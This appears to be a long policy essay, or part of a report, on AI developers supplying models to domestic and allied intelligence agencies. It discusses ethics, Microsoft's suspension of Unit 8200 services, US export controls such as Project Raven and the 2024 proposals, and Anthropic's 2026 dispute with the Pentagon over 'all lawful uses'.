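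In philosophy, partiality means giving extra weight to the interests of people you have a special relationship with. Citizens of one country share institutions, pay for a common defence and depend on each other to maintain both. A developer also depends on these institutions and this defence, because foreign governments try to steal its models. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that a bug in an OpenAI meeting room was among the incidents that have made Silicon Valley pay attention to espionage. A company that relies on its country's counterintelligence for protection has some reason to contribute to it.

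Legal accountability strengthens this reason. An American developer's staff can vote, sue, testify to Congress and talk to reporters about what the NSA does, but they have no comparable influence over China's Ministry of State Security. If people should support only power they can help control, they should prefer to help their own government. Engineers in any country with working courts and elections can apply the same principle.

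The differences between governments matter even more, because a developer supplies an agency rather than a single operation. The NSA and the Ministry of State Security might read the island ministers' messages in the same way and do the same harm. But the Chinese agency could then use the same model to find a Uyghur exile whose mother is still in Xinjiang. American agencies have abused their powers too, sometimes badly, but they do not run a comparable system for suppressing dissent at home and abroad. This is a good reason to refuse the Chinese agency any help, even with operations that might be acceptable alone.

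The best objection is that American accountability mostly protects Americans. The locksmith can open a door for the police because the people behind it live under the same law and can complain to the same courts if the police had no right to enter. The island's ministers didn't vote for anyone in Washington, have no real hope of suing the NSA successfully, and live in a country where the break-in is a crime. From their point of view, an American election gives the United States no more right to read their messages than a Politburo decision would give China.

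Favouring some people is also different from harming others for their benefit. A father may spend his money on his own daughter's education rather than a stranger's, but he may not steal the stranger's savings to pay for it. Similarly, partiality can explain why an American company would lend engineers to the NSA before lending them to India, but it can't justify the NSA breaking into the island's phone company. Whether the break-in is permissible depends on whether it meets a standard the islanders could also accept, such as Fabre's requirement that it prevent a serious violation of people's rights.

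The objection shows that partiality is not a complete defence, but it can still play a smaller role. A developer could first ask whether an agency's work is justified to the people it affects, and then favour its own country among the agencies that pass. It would have to judge the NSA honestly by that test, and outsiders have some reason to doubt that the companies are well placed to do so. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, and Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, according to Constantin. Both know how agencies work, but they spent much of their careers serving the US government.

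### Where the rules run out

A developer can enforce any of these rules only on models it controls, and even then imperfectly. Users in Iran reached Claude through foreign connections despite Anthropic's regional block, and criminals sell stolen access. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that an attacker may use several companies' models at different stages of one operation. A banned foreign agency still loses its accounts, has to rebuild its methods around another model, and may have its operation described in a public report.

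Bans are much less effective for open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, because users run their own copies. In 2024 Chinese researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army described how they had adapted Llama to gather and process military intelligence, although Meta's terms prohibited this use. Mali's surveillance system ran on a local model too. Anthropic banned the consultant who had designed it, so he lost his programming assistant, but the intelligence service still had the system.

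## How should allied states be treated?

An allied state's agencies may want to buy a developer's model, and the developer's home government may want to use the same model to spy on that ally. Either use may expose the data of people in the allied country. A developer needs to decide on each use separately. For example, France could be a good customer for software that finds security flaws, while the NSA would still want to read the French foreign ministry's email.

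### Allied agencies as customers

British agencies were among the first foreign users of Anthropic's restricted models. In April 2026 the NSA's British counterparts said they could use Mythos Preview through their country's AI Security Institute, Axios reported. In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, from over 15 countries, to Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not name them, but Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, which intercepts foreign communications as the NSA does, welcomed the Australian government's inclusion. The new members reportedly also included NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and organisations in eleven other countries.

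Two of those countries, Switzerland and India, have no defence treaty with the United States, so Anthropic evidently didn't require an alliance. It chose organisations because an attack on their software would do great harm. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

OpenAI has organised its programme by country. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists cyber-defence partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU bodies such as ENISA, as well as work with Britain on security and testing. New Zealand is the only member of the Five Eyes, the English-speaking intelligence partnership, that the document doesn't mention.

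ENISA's experience shows that such access can be uncertain. Anthropic offered it Mythos in late May, but the two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much access the company would have to EU systems, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. Some early testers, including the security firm Dragos, kept the older preview, but ENISA had no access (Constantin 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). The European Commission objected that such controls "should not be discriminatory" (Bertuzzi 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*) and raised the matter with the White House.

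Washington lifted the order on June 30, but ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September. It had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Neither ENISA nor Britain's AI Security Institute got the next version, Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners "only in some cases".

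All the allied access that developers have announced is for defence or testing. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use the model only defensively. That limit hardly restricts ENISA, which doesn't spy on anyone. It matters more for the Australian Signals Directorate or Britain's GCHQ, which protect their own countries' networks and also break into foreign ones. An analyst at either agency could use a model to find flaws in a foreign ministry's software as easily as in a hospital's. No public account describes Anthropic or OpenAI sending engineers to help an allied agency collect intelligence, as Anthropic reportedly did for the NSA.

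There is a decent case for going further with some allies. Britain's rules for approving hacking, for example, are stricter than the NSA's. OpenAI's principles leave room for such work but don't treat alliance alone as enough to qualify a partner. A developer also has to consider what the allies it accepts share with each other.

Suppose a British agency uses OpenAI's model to profile thousands of Americans and gives the results to the NSA. OpenAI's contract with the Department of War excludes the NSA, but here the NSA hasn't used the model, only received the results. OpenAI also defines mass domestic surveillance as surveillance by a government of people within its own jurisdiction, so a British agency's surveillance of Americans falls outside the definition. The Five Eyes agencies have an understanding not to target each other's citizens, but it has exceptions. A developer that sells to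 several allied agencies would need to protect the same people in every contract and restrict what the customers pass on.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A supplier may know little about what a friendly state's intelligence agency does with its product, as Microsoft found with Israel. Israel has no mutual defence treaty with the United States but is one of its closest military partners. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the *Guardian*, reported that Israel's signals intelligence unit was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources inside the company and Israeli intelligence.

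Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. With Azure, the unit could record the calls of the population of Gaza and the West Bank, and sources said its goal was to store "a million calls an hour". Several sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. Three said the unit had used it to plan airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it looked in the archive for an excuse. Stopping attacks is a just cause by most ethical tests, but recording nearly everyone fails the requirement to separate legitimate targets from other people.

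Microsoft (2025) had already announced in May 2025 that an internal review and an outside firm had found no breach of its terms in its work for Israel's defence ministry. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers. After the August article, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The investigators never opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises not to look at customers' content in such inquiries. They relied on the company's own accounts, documents and messages, which could support only part of what the article reported. The table compares the allegations, including some collected in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), with what Microsoft has published.

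| What journalists reported | What Microsoft has published |
|---|---|
| Servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, an unknown share of it Unit 8200's | The ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft gives no quantity |
| The unit used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls | Microsoft provided the ministry with AI services, including language translation, and found evidence that it used AI services. Microsoft doesn't say whether the unit used them on intercepted calls |
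| The recordings were of civilians | Nobody checked, because nobody opened the files |
| The calls helped the army choose targets | The May review found no evidence of harm, and the final summary makes no finding on this |
| Microsoft engineers worked with the unit daily, and local executives could guess what it was storing | Microsoft denied knowing of any surveillance of civilians |

This was enough for Microsoft to act. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees on September 25, 2025, the company's president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the ministry had a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. The digital rights group EFF complained in May 2026 that Microsoft still hadn't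 specified which services it had suspended. Microsoft kept working on Israel's cybersecurity, and the ministry kept many of its other agreements, including licences for Windows and Office.

The withdrawal probably did little to protect the people in the recordings. Within days of the article, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the *Guardian* report quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. But a large customer still lost a supplier for surveilling foreigners, so a company can enforce such a rule against a friendly government.

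Microsoft acted on information from outside the company. Smith thanked the *Guardian* for its reporting and said the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. An AI developer faces the same obstacle on an ally's classified network, so the review before signing is more important. Microsoft has since tightened its review of national security contracts.

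Microsoft is also reviewing how it handles foreign security clearances. An employee in Israel with an Israeli clearance may know what the customer is doing but be forbidden by law to tell headquarters. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its local branch was open with headquarters about the ministry's work. The head of the branch left in May 2026. A developer that opens an office in an allied capital and staffs it with cleared former intelligence officers should expect the same problem.

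### Spying on the allies themselves

Governments spy on their allies to learn whether they will keep up sanctions, what they will concede in a trade negotiation, and whether they are dealing secretly with an enemy. After the reports in October 2013 about monitoring of Chancellor Merkel's phone, the White House said that the United States was not monitoring her communications and would not do so in future, but it didn't say whether the United States had done so in the past. German prosecutors opened an investigation in 2014 and closed it a year later for lack of evidence that would stand up in court.

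In January 2014 President Obama promised not to monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national security purpose. The promise didn't cover their ministers or advisers, and a later president could drop it.

Germany wanted a firmer commitment from the United States. Merkel's chief of staff had announced in August 2013 that the United States was offering an agreement not to spy on each other, but the talks failed within months. Obama said in May 2014 that the United States had no blanket no-spy agreement with any country. Even the understanding within the Five Eyes is conditional. According to a draft NSA directive from 2005 that Edward Snowden leaked, the United States and Britain had agreed not to target each other's citizens, but each kept the right to do so when its national interest required. It is not surprising that these agreements fail, since governments can't easily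 verify each other's promises not to spy and give up an advantage by keeping their own.

The Danish broadcaster DR and several European partners reported in May 2021 that the NSA had spied on allied politicians through internet cables that cross Denmark. Denmark's military intelligence service had given the NSA access to the cables. Between 2012 and 2014, the NSA searched the traffic using the phone numbers of politicians in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway, including Angela Merkel's. The Danish service discovered this through a secret internal inquiry completed in 2015. A software supplier is unlikely to learn how an intelligence agency uses its product by asking, since even the Danish service needed an inquiry to learn what its partner was searching for on a shared system.

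Denmark later became a target itself. In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials under the Director of National Intelligence had told American agencies, including the NSA and CIA, to learn more about Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom that President Trump wanted to acquire. The agencies were to study its independence movement and identify people in Greenland and Denmark who supported American aims. Denmark summoned the senior American diplomat in Copenhagen. The Director, Tulsi Gabbard, condemned the leak but did not deny the order.

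A contract that allows "all lawful uses" would let an agency use the model for this work, as long as the agency followed American law. By Cécile Fabre's standard, the case is very different from watching troops gather on a border, because Greenland's politicians threatened nobody's fundamental rights and the collection served an effort to take over their territory. But an alliance alone doesn't make spying wrong. If an ally were secretly helping another country build nuclear weapons, the same standard could justify reading its officials' messages.

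Neither OpenAI's principles nor Anthropic's published exceptions address spying on allies. OpenAI doesn't exclude intelligence operations, and its surveillance ban applies only within a government's own jurisdiction, so its rules wouldn't keep an American agency from reading a Danish minister's email. The contract Anthropic was negotiating with the NSA reportedly barred the agency from processing Americans' data, with no mention of allies. The known targets of the NSA's experiments with Mythos are adversaries of the United States, and there is no evidence that the agency has used the model against an ally.

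The lack of a rule is awkward because the developers now have allies as customers. ENISA uses Mythos 5 to help protect European networks, and the NSA uses a version of Mythos to look for ways into foreign ones. If both found the same flaw in a European ministry's email system, ENISA would want to repair it at once, while the NSA might prefer to leave it open.

Law firms refuse to act for one client against another in a related matter. A developer could similarly refuse to help any customer break into the networks of a government it has agreed to help defend. It couldn't check every query on a classified system, but it could apply the rule to its own engineers and the tools they build. The agency might object that an ally could then protect itself from American spying by paying for the developer's software. The developer could allow exceptions for grave threats if senior officials approved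 them, as Obama did for spying on foreign leaders.

### People outside the United States

A developer's promises to Americans don't protect a Danish teacher whose messages the NSA intercepts. Irion traces this gap to the US Constitution, which restrains surveillance at home but generally not the interception of foreigners' communications abroad. Developers have copied that distinction into their contracts, and she fears this makes everyone else a legitimate target for AI mass surveillance. She wants binding international rules and thinks the EU should insist that its citizens' data get the same safeguards as Americans'.

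The distinction also works badly for Americans once a company has customers abroad. As Privacy International points out, other governments collect data on Americans too, so a developer that promised to protect Americans would also have to write that promise into its foreign contracts.

OpenAI's July principles cover everyone within a government's jurisdiction, including the foreign students and temporary workers whom its contract leaves out. They still don't cover foreigners abroad, such as a teacher in Denmark. OpenAI argues that mass domestic surveillance damages the relationship between a government and the people it governs, but that doesn't explain why foreigners abroad should get no protection.

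The main American protection for people like her is Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022 after the EU's Court of Justice had struck down two arrangements for sending data to the United States. The order requires signals intelligence to be necessary for an approved priority and proportionate to it. It lists twelve purposes for which agencies may collect, such as assessing foreign governments and preventing terrorism. It bars them from collecting to suppress dissent or a free press, to deny people legal counsel, or to disadvantage them because of race, sex or religion, and from stealing trade secrets to help American companies compete. These limits apply regardless of a person's nationality.

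The order also lets people in countries that the Attorney General has approved, including those in the EU, complain about unlawful surveillance:

1. The person complains to her national data protection authority, which forwards the complaint to Washington. She doesn't have to prove that an agency collected her data.
2. A civil liberties officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates and can order a remedy.
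3. If she is dissatisfied, she can appeal to the Data Protection Review Court, a panel inside the executive branch whose judges come from outside the government. A security-cleared advocate argues on her behalf.
4. The court tells her that it either found no violation or ordered a remedy. It doesn't tell her which.

The order was still in force in March 2026, but Irion doubted how much protection it gave under the Trump administration. A president can revoke it, or add to the permitted purposes and keep the additions secret. The EU's General Court accepted the order's safeguards in September 2025, when it upheld the current transfer agreement. The French legislator who had brought the case appealed. The order covers only signals intelligence, so it probably doesn't apply to location records that an agency buys from a broker.

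A developer could forbid the same purposes in its contracts as the order does. The agency would have little ground to object, since it already has to obey these limits, and they would still bind it by contract if a president revoked the order. They wouldn't stop the NSA from reading a foreign ministry's email, but they would give a Danish journalist some protection regardless of her nationality.

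European law restricts AI work for intelligence agencies less than its reputation suggests. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" using them, so a private company that runs such a system for an agency is exempt too. The exemption exists because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, and governments were unwilling to let the EU regulate their spies. If a police force uses the same system for ordinary crime, the act applies to that use. A developer that sells the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe must also follow the act's rules for those models, even if it works for intelligence agencies. The European Convention on Human Rights still restricts European agencies, but not the NSA.

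### Allies with their own developers

Allied governments can also reduce their dependence on American companies. When the June order cut Europeans off from Anthropic's newest models, the European Commission called it further proof that the EU needed technological independence, according to *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive* (Jones, 2026).

France had started earlier, in January 2026, when its defence ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that makes large language models. The agreement gives the armed forces and the ministry's other branches access to Mistral's models and services, running on French infrastructure. The United States therefore can't simply cut off access with an export order, and no American company has to decide whether a French operation deserves its support. The ministry oversees France's foreign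 intelligence service, the DGSE, but the announcement didn't establish that the DGSE would use the models.

This independence is incomplete. Mistral relies on chips from the American company Nvidia, and France's domestic intelligence service renewed its contract with the American firm Palantir in December 2025. A smaller country may have no developer like Mistral, and would then have to choose a foreign supplier or run an open-weight model itself.

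Relying on domestic AI developers also doesn't settle what those developers owe foreigners. The French developer Mistral has users in Germany and the United States, and French agencies spy on allies too. If a French agency asked Mistral to help read a German ministry's email, the company would have to choose between its government and its German users, as American developers do when the NSA's target is an ally.

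## What do export controls forbid, and can a government force a developer to help?

American export law bars developers from helping certain foreign intelligence agencies without a licence, which the government usually refuses. No general law makes a developer serve American agencies. But the government buys from developers, controls their exports and can order some kinds of help, so refusing to help can be expensive, as Anthropic found in 2026.

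### Foreign agencies that developers may not help

The United States has two main systems of export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security covers civilian products, including software, that could also have military uses. The State Department runs a stricter system for weapons and related services.

Section 744.22 of the US Commerce Department's export rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, covers the military intelligence services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few countries that the United States embargoes or lists as sponsors of terrorism. The rule names Russia's GRU, North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau and the intelligence bureau of China's Joint Staff Department as examples. Nobody may knowingly send a product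 to these countries' military intelligence services without a licence, and the bureau reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Many export rules apply only to listed technologies, but this one covers everything under the bureau's authority. A private copy of an AI model would therefore need a licence even if other foreign customers could buy it freely.

A companion rule, section 744.6, forbids any "U.S. person" to "support" the same agencies without a licence, according to *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Export law defines "U.S. person" more broadly than surveillance law does, and includes American companies and anyone in the United States. Support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist the agency. This matters for AI because a customer who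 uses a model over the internet never receives a copy, so a developer might otherwise argue that it had exported nothing.

A company that doesn't ask who its customer is can still be punished for breaking these rules. Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, sold to a Chinese customer whose name was an alias for a blacklisted military university. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the bureau thought Cadence had "reason to know" this. Cadence pleaded guilty in 2025, and its penalties came to $140 million. Later that year, the bureau extended its blacklists to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones, a few weeks after Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese owners. The bureau suspended the change within two months, during trade talks with China.

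Both rules on military intelligence cover the GRU but not civilian agencies such as Russia's foreign intelligence service or China's Ministry of State Security. Another section, 744.21, partly fills the gap by treating civilian intelligence agencies as military customers. It covers every product for Russia and Belarus but only listed ones for China, according to a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security. It doesn't restrict services by U.S. persons. An American engineer who advised the Ministry of State Security would risk violating espionage and computer crime laws, and possibly sanctions, but not the rule on supporting military intelligence.

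### Project Raven

The State Department's arms regulations can cover civilian agencies too. eCFR's *Defense service* defines the term to include helping any foreigner develop, maintain, operate or use a "defense article", an item on the government's munitions list. This applies even if the foreigner works for an ally, although the department has exempted much of the arms trade with Britain and Australia since 2024.

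The Justice Department applied this rule to three Americans who had worked for the United Arab Emirates. Project Raven, which Reuters revealed in January 2019, was a hacking operation in Abu Dhabi that employed more than a dozen former American intelligence staff. It began under CyberPoint, a Maryland company with State Department approval. According to the Justice Department, the approval required the company to get American permission before releasing information about breaking into networks, and forbade it to target Americans.

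Around the start of 2016 the Emirates moved the work to a local company, DarkMatter, and the Americans had to join it or go home. CyberPoint's approval no longer covered those who stayed. The team used a tool called Karma, which could take messages, photos and locations from an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything. Reuters reported that its targets included the emir of Qatar and a Yemeni winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. The operation also spied on Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist who later went to prison. Lori Stroud, a former NSA analyst on the team, objected when she found that it was also targeting Americans.

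In September 2021 the Justice Department charged three former managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, with conspiring to break the arms export and computer crime laws. Prosecutors said the men had carried on despite repeated warnings that they needed a licence. The department agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men cooperated, paid $1,685,000 between them and gave up any chance of an American security clearance, and none of them went to prison.

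The prosecutors relied on export controls, so they didn't need a law against spying for a friendly country. The munitions list includes some electronic systems designed for intelligence work, and they treated help with the hacking systems as a defense service. By the same reasoning, an American engineer who adapts a model to break into networks for a foreign agency probably needs a State Department licence, while one who installs an ordinary translation model for the same agency probably doesn't, because that model isn't on the munitions list.

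A licence wouldn't have solved the moral problem, because the conditions that prosecutors described protected Americans but not Emirati dissidents. Congress responded to the affair with another restriction, which since 2022 has barred many former intelligence employees from working for a foreign government for at least 30 months after they leave. This matters to AI developers because they hire from the same agencies.

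### The 2024 proposals

In July 2024 the Biden administration tried to close the gaps in both systems. The Department of State (2024) proposed treating intelligence assistance to a foreign government as a defense service even when it involved no defense article. The department argued that training or consulting can give as much advantage as equipment. It planned to define the restricted help broadly and then list exceptions, a method it calls "catch and release".

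The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed dropping the word "military" from its rules, which would then have covered the civilian intelligence agencies of 45 countries, including China, Russia, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Pakistan and Vietnam. The rules would also have covered private companies that did the agencies' work. The bureau's list of that work resembles the intelligence cycle, from planning and processing to analysis and dissemination. Americans would have needed a licence even to provide routine computer support, which is close to office use, the second rung of the ladder.

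A third proposal, also from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), covered foreign security services and facial recognition. The proposal mattered because a police force or security agency can do as much harm to dissidents as a foreign intelligence service.

The table compares the rules in force with the proposals.

| Customer | Sending it a model today | Americans working for it today | Under the 2024 proposals |
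|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's GRU | Licence needed, with refusal presumed | Licence needed, with refusal presumed | Licence needed, with a policy of refusal |
| China's Ministry of State Security | Licence needed for listed products | Licence needed for a defense service, but no rule on general help | Licence needed for all products and most help, with refusal presumed |
| An Emirati civilian intelligence agency | Licence needed if the product itself is controlled | Licence needed for a defense service | Licence needed for all products and most help, decided case by case |
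| Britain's GCHQ | Licence needed if the product itself is controlled | Licence needed for a defense service, with broad exemptions | State Department approval for intelligence help, with exceptions |

India and Israel are not among the 45 countries because the bureau counts them among governments that cooperate closely on export controls. The bureau's proposal therefore wouldn't have affected a company supplying Israel's Unit 8200, though the State Department's might have.

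Neither department appears to have adopted its proposal. The definition of a defense service was unchanged in June 2026, and section 744.6 still covered only military intelligence in August. In November 2026 Commerce used section 744.24, the number it had reserved for intelligence customers, for a rule on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Policy towards the Emirates has instead loosened, since Commerce gave the country more favourable treatment in July.

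The November rule also abolished a separate export category for the weights of advanced AI models, which the Biden administration had created in its last days and the Trump administration had never enforced. The rule on military intelligence should still cover unpublished weights, because it doesn't depend on that category. It doesn't cover published weights such as Llama's, since the regulations exclude published software.

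### NSO Group and China's draft controls

A government can also blacklist a foreign company that supplies spies. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put the Israeli company NSO Group on its Entity List, so anyone sending it American products needs a licence. NSO sells Pegasus, software that takes over a target's phone. Commerce said foreign governments had used NSO's tools against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers. Israel's defence ministry had licensed NSO's exports, so a supplier can follow its own government's rules and still be punished by another government for what its customers do. An AI developer that customised models for foreign police or intelligence agencies would run a similar risk.

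On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). A Chinese developer would need permission to install a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. Open-source technology that is already public would be exempt. Beijing could therefore stop a developer from installing a restricted model on a foreign intelligence agency's classified network, where the developer couldn't see what the agency did with it. Unlike the American rules, the draft defines its restrictions by type of technology, with no special category for spies.

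### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic was willing to work for the American military but disagreed with the Pentagon over the terms. Its contracts forbade two uses, which the appeals court later described as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that draws on the court's opinion, dates the start of the dispute to January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (now Secretary of War) told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

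Emails released in court that summer show how the talks failed. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote to Amodei in January that he hoped to hear a "revised POV". Amodei repeated his two limits. Michael called them "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). In a February 15 email, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei wrote that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". He also objected that American law permits some domestic surveillance.

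Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept the new wording. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. According to Amodei, the Department had also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry, to force the company to remove its safeguards. He called these threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

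On February 27 Hegseth announced the designation, and OpenAI signed its contract for classified networks the same day. Events then moved quickly:

- On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk.
- On March 4, Anthropic received the notice. Michael emailed Amodei the same day to say that "we are very close here" to agreeing on language.
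- On March 5, Michael announced that there was no active negotiation.
- On March 6, the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The March 4 email, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes from a court filing, is awkward for the government. If Claude was too dangerous for the Department's systems on March 3, it is hard to see how rewording the contract could have made it safe a day later. The government could answer that the danger came from Anthropic's restrictions and would have ended with them, but that would make the designation look like a way to win a dispute over contract terms.

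Michael also held stock in xAI, a rival developer, according to financial disclosures that the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported. That is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove the stock affected the decision, which Hegseth made.

### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon used two different procurement laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged them in separate courts. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's action, calling it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The judge thought the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment protects as free speech. An appeals court sided with the government in April, The Next Web reported, and the litigation continued. In August the California court ruled that the designation it was reviewing was unconstitutional retaliation.

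The other case went to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. On September 25 the court upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 by two votes to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that the Department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude by the Department or its contractors posed a security risk.

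According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning could apply to almost any developer that keeps some control over its product. OpenAI, for instance, runs its model for the Pentagon in the cloud and can update the software that checks for forbidden uses. The Pentagon agreed to that arrangement, but a later Secretary could call it a risk. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, similarly warns of growing uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

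Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with the California decision. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warned companies could now be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

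The September ruling stands unless the full court takes the case, and by November 20 it had not said whether it would. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the disagreement with the California court gives the judges another reason to take this one.

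### Who should set the limits?

The government has a serious case for setting the limits itself. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will work during an operation, and a supplier that can restrict or change the model could stop it from working. In an analysis published by CEPA, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, Elly Rostoum writes that the government sees built-in safeguards as "blunt instruments" that interfere with lawful intelligence work. For example, a model can't check whether an analyst has a court order, so it may refuse a request that a judge has approved. If every supplier wrote its own rules, what an agency could do would also depend on which product it had bought, even though Congress had given it the same powers in every case. Rostoum also notes that the Pentagon used to build critical technology itself or tightly control its production, whereas private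 companies with shareholders around the world now develop the leading AI systems.

Anthropic can reply that suppliers often sell products with conditions, and a customer who dislikes them can buy something else. The Department had accepted both limits in earlier contracts, and Amodei said that, as far as Anthropic knew, neither had slowed the military's use of Claude. The company also knows its models' weaknesses better than the customer does. If it thinks a model is too unreliable to select targets alone, it has good reason not to sell the model for that purpose, just as an aircraft maker would refuse to certify a plane for weather it can't fly in. Its argument on domestic surveillance is more political, since it wants to prevent something that Congress still allows.

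The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Amodei conceded that the Department may choose contractors that share its views, and he offered to help it switch suppliers. The government's arguments are good reasons to choose another contractor, but much weaker reasons to designate Anthropic a security risk, a designation that also keeps other contractors from using Claude in the Department's systems. The case for the designation is weaker still because the White House approved an exemption so that the NSA could keep using Anthropic's technology.

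Amodei's point about the two threats is less convincing than it first appears, because a product can be essential even when its supplier is untrustworthy, as when an army depends on a single foreign factory for ammunition. The government would then want to secure the product and reduce the supplier's control. But governments would usually distrust a supplier because of ties to an enemy or signs of sabotage, whereas Anthropic was threatened for openly stating its terms.

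### The June export order

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to order Anthropic, an American developer, to limit foreign access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for all customers, including Americans (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). It probably had no quick way to separate American users from foreign ones. Checking users' locations wouldn't have been enough, because export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

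By June 23 the American government had lost some access too. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, linked the loss to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, while Defense One ran the same story under a headline that attributed it to White House limits. An order about foreign access wouldn't ordinarily stop an American agency from using a model. The NSA may have lost access because Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone, because officials restricted the agency directly, or both.

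Commerce let both models return at the end of the month, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). The suspension had lasted less than three weeks.

Export law suits quick action of this kind. Under sections 744.6 and 744.22, the bureau can tell a single company that it needs a licence for something other companies may do without one. Under section 744.6, it can give this notice orally if it confirms it in writing within two working days. The bureau does not need to consult the public or get a judge's approval first, although the company can sue afterwards.

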